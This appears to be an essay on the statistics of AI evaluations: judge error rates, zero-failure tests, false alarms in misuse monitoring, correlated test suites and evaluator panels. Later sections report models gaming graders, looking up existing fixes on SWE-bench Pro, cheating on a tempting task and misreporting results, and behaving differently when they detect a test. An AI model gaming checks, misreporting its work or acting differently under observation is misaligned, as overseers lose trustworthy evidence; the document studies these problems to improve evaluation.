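The number of human labels needed depends on the margin. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that applies PPI corrections to standard statistical tests and does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. That is the minimum for reliable statistics, but certification requires more. By the formula above, with 15 labels and a judge that has a 5% error rate, the smallest certifiable margin is about 10.3 points, which exceeds the 10-point maximum possible with a 90% threshold.

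Arawjo also warns that a judge's close agreement with people is not a reason to skip the correction. In simulations with numerical scores, tests on raw judge scores were most likely to find false differences when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual standards. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error, just as a longer test makes agent B more certain to fail.

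Prior knowledge about the judge can partly replace human labels. Feng and colleagues restricted the estimates of a and b to a plausible range, for example by assuming that the judge is better than chance. The test then missed fewer good systems, mainly when there were fewer than 50 human labels. But if the judge is worse than the assumed range allows, the test can certify bad systems too often.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take the range from the calibration data instead. They compute an interval that should contain each error rate with 75% probability, then find the compliance rate and the error rates within those intervals that best fit all the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident marks separately lowered it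 by up to about 30%. Both gains were largest when there were few human labels. The method reduces variance by introducing some bias, which is sensible for estimating a score but riskier for a safety test, where an upward bias could cause a system below the threshold to pass.

A judge can also leave trials unmarked when its uncertainty is high. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty cut-off that, with high confidence, keeps the judge's error rate on the trials it marks below a chosen limit. For a pass/fail test, someone would still have to label the remaining trials, since a system may well comply less often on them. The limit also covers both kinds of error combined. If 95% of the marked trials are compliant, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 5%, although its b is 100%.

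Whichever method developers use, they need fresh labels after choosing the judge. A developer who tries ten judges on one calibration set and keeps the best will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck, and so underestimate its error rates. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on a separate set of labeled trials or, if that is impossible, applying a stricter significance level. Arawjo found that tools for building language-model judges rarely separate the labels used to choose a judge from those used to estimate its error rates.

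## Thresholds close to 100 percent

Safety requirements are often much stricter than 90%. If an agent may break a rule in at most one conversation in 1,000, the pass threshold is 99.9% and no agent can have a margin above 0.1 percentage points. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of compliant conversations would give even a flawless agent an average score of 99%, which is below the threshold. Margin therefore offers little protection against evaluator error here, because even the widest possible margin absorbs a false-fail rate of only 0.1%.

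Correcting the bar for the judge's errors hardly helps. Suppose the airline's judge catches every violation but has that 1% false-fail rate. It would fail 1% of a flawless agent's conversations and about 1.1% of those of an agent exactly at the bar. To tell these agents apart, the airline would have to know the false-fail rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. Under Feng and colleagues' calibration formula, it would need about 27,000 human labels on compliant conversations before a flawless agent passed even half the time. With about 3,000 human labels and no judge, a flawless agent would always pass.

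### False alarms and rare events

Anthropic's system for detecting misuse of its models illustrates how far false alarms can outnumber rare events. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that asks the model to assess the safety of the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority cases.

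Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the method would flag 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 13 false alarms for every real case. It would flag 1.08% of all conversations, more than ten times the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the flagged share would rise only to 1.15%.

The stronger classifier can also be wrong, however. Harmful conversations that both methods miss do not lower the 78% figure, and some of the apparent false alarms may be real harms that the stronger classifier missed. Such misses probably happen at least sometimes, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But even if a tenth of the 9,990 alarms were real, about 9,000 false ones would remain.

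A 1% false-positive rate may be acceptable for choosing which conversations people should review, especially since each assessment includes a priority score, but it is far too high for a test that compares the number of flags with a 99.9% pass threshold.

### The margin as a ratio

Near 100%, a margin in percentage points is a poor measure of how safe a system is. With a 99.9% threshold, an agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a margin of 0.09 points, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a margin of 0.099. The second agent fails a tenth as often, but the margins are almost the same.

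A more useful measure is the highest failure rate the bar allows divided by the system's true failure rate:

R = (1 − t)/(1 − p).

A system exactly at the bar has a ratio of 1, and one that fails half as often as the bar allows has a ratio of 2. At the airline's original 90% bar, agent A had a ratio of 10 and agent B had a ratio of 1.25.

The ratio determines how a system does on a zero-failure test, which passes a system only if every trial is clean. A system with true compliance rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the tester chooses n so that a system failing at exactly 0.1% would pass no more than 5% of the time. That takes 2,995 trials. These are the chances of passing, with a perfect evaluator:

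| True failure rate | Margin | Ratio | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.05% | 0.05 points | 2 | 22% |
| 0.02% | 0.08 points | 5 | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.09 points | 10 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 0.099 points | 100 | 97% |

When failure rates are small, the chance of passing is close to 0.05 raised to the power 1/R at any bar, but a higher bar requires more trials. Agent A and the system in the table with a ratio of 10 have the same ratio and pass about equally often. Agent A's test, at a 90% bar, takes 29 trials, while the other system's takes about a hundred times as many.

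A wide margin still matters a great deal near 100%, but it mainly protects against bad luck and does not protect against false fails. If the evaluator wrongly fails just 0.01% of compliant trials, a flawless system passes the 2,995-trial test only 74% of the time, because one false fail has the same effect as a real failure. At a false-fail rate of 0.1%, it passes 5% of the time.

Factories have the same problem with sampling plans that reject a batch if the sample contains any defect. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found that inspection error rates as low as 1% drastically cut the chance of acceptance. For finite batches, the usual binomial approximation also overstated that chance when defects were very rare.

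### What a clean run shows

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this rule, called the rule of three, to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up.

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can show that a model's harm rate is below 0.57%. That is enough for a limit of 1%, which requires only 299 prompts. But a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of getting through AdvBench without a failure. The largest suite has 2,100 questions, too few to establish a rate below 0.1%. A limit of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials, and one in 100,000 about 300,000.

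Kaur also asks how strongly a clean run favors a model that fails half as often as another. If the two failure rates are 0.5% and 1%, 520 clean prompts raise the odds in favor of the safer model by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures but nearly uninformative about very rare ones. A longer benchmark is informative about rarer failures, but some failures will always be too rare for it to tell us much about them.

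A tester can also allow some failures. A plan of 4,742 trials with one failure allowed keeps the same 5% risk and passes a system with a ratio of 10 about 92% of the time, up from 74%. A system with a ratio of 2 needs roughly 19,400 trials, with 12 failures allowed, to pass about 80% of the time.

### Calling a dangerous capability absent

Similar arithmetic applies when a developer wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as helping to build a weapon. Here a trial counts as non-compliant if the model succeeds at the task. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test. The developer may call the capability absent only after rejecting the hypothesis that the model succeeds at or above a stated threshold rate. They derive exact tests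 for any number of trials, and curves showing how likely the tests are to confirm absence when the capability is absent or rare enough.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version. After each trial, the tester updates the odds of an acceptable success rate against an unacceptable one, and stops when the odds are strong enough either way. They report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For the 99.9% bar, a standard sequential test with the same risks as the one-failure plan would pass a flawless system after about 3,200 trials instead of 4,742. Each failure would add about 2,600 clean trials to the number required. But no procedure that limits the risk of a wrong pass to 5% can pass a system in fewer than 2,995 trials, because a system exactly at the bar would get through any shorter run without a failure more than 5% of the time.

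Testing several capabilities at once makes the requirement stricter. The Bonferroni correction, one of two the paper covers, divides the allowed risk by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and an overall risk of 5%, each needs 5,296 clean trials. A model with a true rate of 0.01% on every capability, a ratio of 10, would pass any one test 59% of the time. If the results are independent, it would pass all ten about once in 200 attempts.

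Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited findings that a capability was absent were based on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

### Checking every flagged failure

The usual remedy for false fails is to have a person check every trial that the evaluator marks as a failure. In a 2,995-trial test of a flawless agent, a 1% false-fail rate means the reviewer reads about 30 conversations instead of all 2,995.

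The reviewer has to be very accurate. If the reviewer wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, the combined false-fail rate is 0.01%, and a flawless agent passes a zero-failure test only 74% of the time. A second opinion on each confirmed failure would take little extra work and remove most of this risk.

Review does nothing about the violations that the evaluator passes, because nobody looks at them. After review, the expected share of confirmed failures is (1 − b)(1 − p), so a zero-failure test needs about

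n = 3/[(1 − b)(1 − t)]

trials. If the evaluator catches 60% of failures, showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 4,992 clean trials instead of 2,995. At the 20% catch rate that *Catching One in Five* reported, it would take about 15,000. A developer who ran only 2,995 trials with the 60% evaluator would pass a system exactly at the limit 17% of the time, not 5%.

If the developer knows the catch rate and lengthens the test to match, the extra trials make up for the missed failures, and each system's chance of passing returns to the figure in the table of ratios.

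Review also changes how strict the evaluator should be. The next table takes the evaluator with a d′ of 2 from the discussion of signal detection and gives the length of a zero-failure test at a 99.9% bar, with the number of false alarms that people would have to check:

| Criterion (c) | a | b | Trials | False alarms to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (strict) | 50% | 2% | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| 0 (balanced) | 16% | 16% | 3,600 | 570 |
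| −0.5 | 7% | 31% | 4,300 | 290 |
| −1 (lenient) | 2% | 50% | 6,000 | 140 |

The lenient evaluator needs twice as many trials as the strict one but less than a tenth of the human work. It is the better choice when trials are cheap and reviewers are expensive, provided the developer knows that the evaluator misses half of the failures.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes large numbers of false alarms at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools and uses language-model judges to look for problems such as unsafe advice or factual errors. Over six months, the judges marked 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to corroborate 94% of those failures. In one incident, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, although the product's answers had not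 become worse.

The company changed some of the judge models, rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures counted, and for many checks required several runs of the same judge to agree on a failure. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags from 21 evaluators fell from 4,002 to 88. The number of flags that were real failures rose from 24 (0.6%) to 43 (48.9%).

Across about 52,000 verdicts by the 21 evaluators on the benchmark, the rate of false flags fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. If nobody reviewed the flags, even the lower rate would use up nearly all of the 0.1% of failures that a 99.9% threshold allows.

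Repeated runs helped because many of the original flags were not reproducible. But requiring every run to agree can hide real failures. If a single run catches a violation 80% of the time and the runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only about a third of the time.

### Planting known faults

Once people review the flags, the main unknown is the evaluator's catch rate. It is hard to estimate from ordinary test data, because a random sample of 1,000 trials from a system at the 99.9% bar contains about one violation. A developer can plant faults and count how many the evaluator finds. Software engineers check their own tests this way and call it mutation testing.

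Rohlfs and colleagues built 570 synthetic severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each of the 21 evaluators. After the changes, each evaluator caught all of its cases. But for the evaluator with only 12 cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate has a lower bound of 73.5%.

Uncertainty about the catch rate makes the main test longer. If an evaluator finds 60 of 100 planted faults, its catch rate could plausibly be as low as 51%. Allowing for that raises the number of clean trials needed from 4,992 to about 5,800. The combined risk of a wrong pass could still be as high as 10%, because the catch-rate estimate and the main test each carry a 5% risk.

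The planted fault can also be a whole model. A developer could train one model to flatter users in 5% of conversations and another to do it in 50%, then run the full evaluation on both to see how strong the flaw must be before the evaluation detects it. This tests the prompts as well as the judge. Kaur similarly recommends using a reference model known to have a dangerous capability, and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

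Planted faults show how well an evaluator finds faults like the planted ones. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of the kinds of failures its developers thought of and 10% of all other failures. If the developers plant only the first kind, they will estimate a catch rate of 90% and run 3,328 trials. If half of the real failures are of the second kind, the true catch rate is 50%, and a system exactly at the limit passes 19% of the time. Planting more faults of the first kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 50%.

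Rohlfs and colleagues designed their cases to be unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones. They describe the set as a check on severe cases, not as an estimate of how many real failures the evaluators catch. Kaur adds that a model that recognizes a test may behave differently from the reference model, and a clean result is then weaker evidence than the reference model's detection rate suggests.

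### Making failures more common

Another approach is to measure failures where they are common and work back to where they are rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did this with versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that they had trained to write more secure code. The task in their main example is to compare two secret codes without the time taken revealing information about them. Two thousand trials typically produced no failures before or after the security training, so they could not show whether it had helped.

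The method has three steps:

1. The researchers compare the model's word-by-word probabilities before and after training, then shift them back in the opposite direction until failures become frequent.
2. They use unlabeled output to choose how far to shift, stopping before failures become so common that the trend levels off.
3. They label about 1,000 outputs at that point. The failures give both the amplified failure rate and an estimate of how fast the rate falls as the shift is undone, which they extend back to the real model.

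In the main example, 124 of 1,024 amplified outputs were failures. A judge with a 1% false-fail rate would wrongly fail only about nine of the other 900, so evaluator error should matter much less than in a direct test. The researchers used automatic checks, however, and did not examine the effect of judge error.

Across 41 comparisons, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, including some rates of a few in 100,000. The ratio margin determines whether that is accurate enough. If the true failure rate is a tenth of the limit, an estimate three times too high is still below the limit, but if the true rate is half the limit, the same error would fail the system. Underestimates are more dangerous for a safety test, and one estimate was about eight times too low.

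The method also requires access to the token probabilities of both versions of the model, and the training must have changed the failure being estimated. The evidence so far covers one small model and short pieces of code. The method estimates only failures that the judge catches, so it would leave out any kind that the judge always misses, however common amplification made it.

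## Errors that are shared between tests or depend on the system

The formulas so far assume that mistakes on different trials are unrelated, that a judge has the same error rates for every system, and that a system behaves in use as it does in the test. They don't account for a judge that misses one kind of violation in every trial, or for several judges that all miss the same kind. When one of these assumptions fails, the true margin can be much smaller than the score suggests, or sometimes larger.

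### Repeated runs of the same task

Developers often reach a large number of trials by running each task several times. But an agent that misreads a customer's request once may misread it on every run, and a judge that mismarks the first run will probably mismark the others. This clustering doesn't change the expected score, but it makes the score vary more from one test to the next. If each task runs s times and the marks within a task have a correlation of w, then n trials are worth only

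n / [1 + (s − 1)w]

independent ones.

With a judge whose error rates are both 5%, agent B needs about 2,200 independent trials. Suppose the airline writes 220 scenarios and runs each ten times, and w is 0.3. Those 2,200 runs are equivalent to only about 600 independent trials. Extra runs hardly help, because unlimited runs of one scenario are equivalent to at most 1/w, or 3.3, independent trials. The limit for all 220 scenarios is therefore about 730. The test is large enough for agent A, which needs about 90 independent trials, but agent B needs more scenarios.

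### How many of the systems that pass are good

A test can be unlikely to pass any particular bad system and still pass more bad systems than good ones. Suppose a developer has 1,010 candidate models, of which ten comply 99% of the time, like agent A, and 1,000 fall short of a 90% bar. The developer gives each one the 91-trial test described earlier, which corrects the bar for a judge with 5% error rates and allows seven marked failures. About eight of the ten good models pass. The number of bad models that pass depends on how far below the bar they are:

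| True rate of the bad models | Chance that each passes | Bad models that pass | Share of passing models that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 90% | 5% | 49 | 14% |
| 85% | 0.3% | 3 | 73% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 99% |

The last column gives the test's precision, which is the share of passing models that are good. When bad candidates are common, precision depends heavily on how far below the threshold they are. A 5% risk of passing a model exactly at the threshold does not mean that 95% of passing models are good.

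A developer could raise precision by requiring models to pass several tests, but the gain is much smaller if the tests miss the same flaws. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how much smaller. The pool again has 1,000 unacceptable models and ten acceptable ones, and a model must pass at least r of k tests. Here the error rates apply to whole tests, each of which wrongly passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and wrongly fails an acceptable one 5% of the time.

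A single test would pass 300 unacceptable models and 9.5 acceptable ones, a precision of 3%. If the tests err independently, requiring a model to pass all of eight tests raises the precision to 99%. The probability of passing all eight is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000, for an unacceptable model and 0.95⁸, or 66%, for an acceptable one.

To represent shared errors, Pollanen gives each model a hidden score on each test:

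√ρ · θ + √(1 − ρ) · ε.

The model passes the test if this score is above a cut-off. Both θ and ε come from a standard bell curve, but a model keeps the same θ for every test and gets a new ε each time. For an unacceptable model, θ represents how hard its flaw is for the tests in general to detect. The latent correlation, ρ, sets how much θ affects the score. The cut-offs for the two kinds of model keep the error rates at 30% and 5% whatever ρ is.

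For a given θ the tests are independent, and a model with cut-off c passes each one with probability

Φ[(√ρ · θ − c)/√(1 − ρ)],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. At a latent correlation of 0.5, an unacceptable model with a θ of 2 (about one in 44 does better) passes each test 90% of the time instead of 30%, so it gets through all eight about four times in ten. Averaging over θ gives the overall chance of passing. These are Pollanen's results for 99% precision when a model must pass every test:

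| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Acceptable models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Longer suites eventually catch well-hidden flaws, but each added test is another chance to fail a good model. Pollanen proves that, in this model, requiring more passes always raises precision when the correlation is the same for both kinds of candidate, so a developer who cares only about precision will require a perfect record. Pollanen recommends the most lenient rule that meets the precision target, because it keeps the most good models. With 20 independent tests, that rule requires 15 passes and keeps nearly all the good models. At a correlation of 0.1, it requires 19 passes and keeps 74%. At 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes gives a precision of only 86%.

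Misjudging the correlation can reduce precision more than allowing one failed test. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 versions of a model, ten of them acceptable, and requires each to pass all 12 tests. Precision is 94% if the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, but 62% if it is 0.4, and the expected number of bad releases rises from 0.4 to 4.3. Allowing one failed test at the assumed correlation would lower precision only to 79%.

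These figures are all calculated from chosen inputs. Nobody has measured a latent correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 in a real release process, and real tests differ in their error rates and may share several separate blind spots. Pollanen also describes a way to certify a rule from labeled models without assuming bell curves. With 20 candidate rules, a pool like the one above and at least 30% of good models passing, this method needs about 221,000 unacceptable models, none of which pass. Few developers could collect that many, and versions from the same training run do not count as independent.

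The two error rates also depend on the margin. Unacceptable models far below the bar would pass each test less than 30% of the time, so the required test suites would be shorter. But if a test never exercises a model's flaw, how far the model falls below the bar in real use doesn't affect its chance of passing that test.

### Panels of evaluators

A developer can also use several evaluators on the same trials. Maisano and colleagues worked out operating characteristic curves for five inspectors who judge the same garments for a fashion house without seeing one another's verdicts. In the medium-error scenario, the invented inspectors wrongly reject between 6% and 30% of good garments and wrongly accept between 5.5% and 44.5% of defective ones. Combining their error rates item by item gives these results for a 90% bar:

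| Rule for passing an item | a | b | Score of a flawless system | Effective bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector with the fewest false fails decides alone | 6% | 11.5% | 94% | 95.2% |
| At least three of five accept it | 4.3% | 6.7% | 95.7% | 93.6% |
| All five accept it | 66% | 0.02% | 34% | Out of reach |

The majority vote does better than any single member, even though three of the five are quite poor. Maisano and colleagues found that the majority rule kept the curve close to that of a perfect inspector unless the errors were very large, whereas the unanimity rule rejected far too many good lots. They conclude that a majority vote reduces the need for precise estimates of each inspector's error rates.

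That conclusion depends on independent errors, as they acknowledge, and language-model judges often share mistakes. Suppose each of five judges wrongly fails 10% of compliant trials. If their mistakes are independent, a majority wrongly fails only 0.9%. Now suppose half of each judge's mistakes occur on confusing trials that every judge fails, and the rest remain independent. The majority then wrongly fails 5.1%, and adding judges cannot bring the rate below 5%. An agent with a nine-point margin can tolerate either rate, but the shared mistakes alone would make agent B miss an uncorrected 90% bar.

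Requiring a unanimous pass is also common when graders check different things. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations lists "all graders must pass" as one way to score a task. If five graders each wrongly fail 2% of compliant work and err independently, together they fail 9.6% of it, nearly all of the 10% failure rate that a 90% threshold allows. A majority vote would not fix this, because an agent that follows the refund rules but skips the identity check has still broken a requirement.

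### Test conditions that move every score

An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel. When only the computing resources changed, scores differed by six percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations (p < 0.01).

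The gap has two causes. The first is that tight limits make some trials crash for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. Allowing up to three times the specified resources cut the infrastructure error rate from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score rose by no more than chance could explain, presumably because many of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. The second cause is that still larger allocations helped agents solve problems they could not solve before, according to ZenML's summary of the work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026).

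Crashes that count as failures lower a score the same way false fails do. If 5.8% of trials crash at random, agent B's score drops from 92% to 86.7% even with a perfect judge, and it fails the test. If 2.1% crash, it scores 90.1% and just passes. Agent A passes in both cases, with 93.3% and 96.9%. By contrast, extra resources that help the agent succeed raise its true compliance rate. If the test machine has ample resources and customers will run the agent on smaller machines, its margin will be smaller in use than in the test.

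Benchmark designers have started to deal with both problems. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1. Scores rose most on tasks where the failures had come from faulty specifications, unsuitable resource limits or environments that drifted over time, and some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then choosing limits that did not affect the results.

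The service that supplies the model can matter as well. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the same open models through different providers and found that some returned errors, empty replies or replies that stopped too early. In that experiment it retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, so an overloaded provider lowered the model's score. (For its own published results, Epoch AI normally clears such errors first.)

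The evidence is less consistent for the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found differences of zero to eight points, but only the largest was clearly more than chance. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study of nearly 500 tasks. The most elaborate and the simplest harnesses had success rates equivalent to within five points, though a third harness did worse. Changing the harness changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, about as many as rerunning the same set-up did.

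Knowing that different test setups give scores within five points of each other would be reassuring for agent A but not for agent B. A developer whose system is close to the pass threshold therefore has to test it with the harness, provider and machine that customers will use, even if the average effect of changing them is small.

### Error rates that change with the system

A corrected bar works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new system as on the calibration set. Suppose its false-fail rate on the new system is higher by Δa and its false-pass rate by Δb. The corrected estimate of the true rate is then off by

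[(1 − p)Δb − pΔa]/J.

For a judge with calibrated error rates of 5%, a three-point rise in the false-fail rate lowers agent B's corrected score from 92% to 88.9%, so B fails. The same rise lowers agent A's score from 99% to 95.7%, and A still passes. A three-point rise in the false-pass rate would raise either score by less than half a point.

Training can cause much larger changes. When developers reward a model for satisfying a grader, the model can learn to do the work better or to produce violations that the grader accepts. Agent C has a true rate of 85% and scores 82% under the airline's original judge. If training leaves its true rate unchanged but raises the judge's false-pass rate from 10% to 62%, its score rises to just over 90%. Correcting this score with the old error rates gives an estimated true rate of 94%, so the airline calculates a margin of four points when the true margin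 is minus five.

The outdated correction also makes it easier for agent C to pass. With the uncorrected bar, agent C passes on average only if the judge accepts at least 62% of its violations. With the corrected bar of 86.5%, accepting 38% is enough. A developer who has trained a system against a judge therefore needs new human labels on that system's own trials, however wide its margin looks.

Some direct evidence suggests that training pushes models toward the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted. The experiment did not measure a false-pass rate for any real grader, and a model that optimizes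 for its grader's approval can raise that rate only where the grader accepts bad work.

Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, audited results on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of the tasks Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the code's history and restricted the internet, Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The tasks with looked-up fixes made up about 55 points of Opus's original score, but it lost only 14 points, so it must have been able to solve most of them without looking up the fix.

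If the restricted scores are the true rates, the open test wrongly passed 52% of Opus's failures and 45% of Composer's. Composer's score therefore dropped more mostly because it had more failures that a retrieved fix could hide. But the rates still differ enough to matter. Using Opus's 52% to correct Composer's score would give 47%, which is seven points too low. Subtracting Opus's 14-point drop instead would give a score nearly seven points too high. The restrictions may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, in which case the false-pass rates were lower.

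Errors in human labels can also depend on the system. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. Relying on the model's own account, peralice first took these for grader errors, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code. Reviewers who rely on an agent's summary could have a higher false-pass rate for agents that write convincing summaries.

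### Choosing the best of several scores

A developer often tests many versions of a system and releases the one with the highest score. That version is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and their standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable.

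Suppose a developer uses a perfect evaluator to test ten versions of an agent, all with a true rate of 89%. Each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so any one version has about a 25% chance of reaching a 90% bar. If the ten scores are independent, at least one version passes about 95% of the time, and the best score averages 91.3%, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who reports the best score would, on average, report a margin of about 1.3 points for a system whose true margin is −1 point.

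The versions will usually differ in quality, so selection is useful, but the winner's score is still biased upward. If their true rates average 88% and also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten again scores about 91.3%. Half of its lead over the average is luck, so its expected true rate is about 89.6%, just under the pass threshold. A winner that scored 97% would stay well above the threshold after a similar correction.

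Running the winner again on new trials removes the luck from its result. In the example with ten equal versions, the winner would pass the second test only 25% of the time. A second test does not help if the winner came first because the judge is unusually lenient toward it. The judge will be just as lenient again, and only trusted labels on the winner's own trials would reveal the leniency. For the same reason, Pollanen warns that the precision of a set of passing models does not apply to a model picked from the set afterwards.

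### Behavior that changes under test

Even a perfect evaluator gives the wrong verdict if the system complies more often in tests than in use. Test awareness shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal states in each audit and a judge score the evidence from 1 to 10. Transcripts that scored 6 or more counted toward these percentages.

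Because Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, as cheema complains, the 43% puts only a loose limit on it. In the worst case for the tester, the model always complies in those 43% of trials and complies at its normal rate, u, in the rest. Its test score would be

0.43 + 0.57u,

so a model needs a true rate of 94.3% in the test to be sure of 90% in use. Agent A would be safe, with at least 98.2% in use, but agent B's rate in use could be as low as 86%. With a 99.9% bar, 2,995 clean trials would contain only about 1,700 informative ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate in use would rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The audits put models in unusual situations, though, and the share could be quite different in routine customer conversations.

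A small experiment by peralice used a task designed to tempt the model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. If passing required no cheating in at least 90% of runs, the model would pass with the line and fail by 24 points without it. The line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and one artificial task is weak evidence of how large the gap is elsewhere.

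OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, so their margins were wider in use than in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

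The two results may be compatible. peralice's line mentioned a test, but it also told the model that its behavior was being measured, which is close to a correct description of the objective. The effect may also vary by model. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model that notices a test may comply more readily with harmful requests, because nothing real seems to be at stake. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which describes the same experiments, reports that steering several open models toward or away from test awareness had significant effects on safety behavior, and that these effects differed between models.

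No fixed allowance for test awareness would suit every system, because even the direction of its effect is uncertain. OpenAI has started to directly track the difference in behavior between evaluation and production. That comparison also needs an evaluator. If the evaluator makes more mistakes on real conversations than on test ones, some of the apparent change in behavior will be evaluator error.

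## Agents that operate near the threshold

Operators usually keep checking an agent after it passes its first test. Each check adds to the risk of a wrong verdict, whether from chance or evaluator error, so a margin that is wide enough for one test can be too narrow for months of monitoring.

### False suspensions

Suppose the airline suspends its agent whenever the judge marks fewer than 90 of the agent's last 100 actions as compliant. The judge wrongly fails 5% of compliant actions and wrongly passes 5% of noncompliant ones. The next table gives the exact chance that a single window of 100 actions leads to suspension. In the last column, the airline requires only 86 actions to be marked compliant, which corrects for the judge's errors.

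| True compliance rate | Perfect judge, 90 required | 5% errors, 90 required | 5% errors, 86 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (agent A) | Almost 0 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 1.1% | 35% | 5% |
| 92% (agent B) | 18% | 69% | 23% |
| 88% (should fail) | 67% | 93% | 63% |

The first three agents all deserve to stay in service. When 90 of 100 actions must pass, the judge's errors raise the effective threshold to 94.4%, so the agent at 95% barely clears it and agent B falls short. Lowering the requirement to account for these errors prevents most of the wrongful suspensions, but the agent at 88% then stays in service 37% of the time instead of 7%. With a perfect judge, it would stay 33% of the time, so most of the remaining mistakes come from the short window, because 100 actions are too few to tell 88% from 92%.

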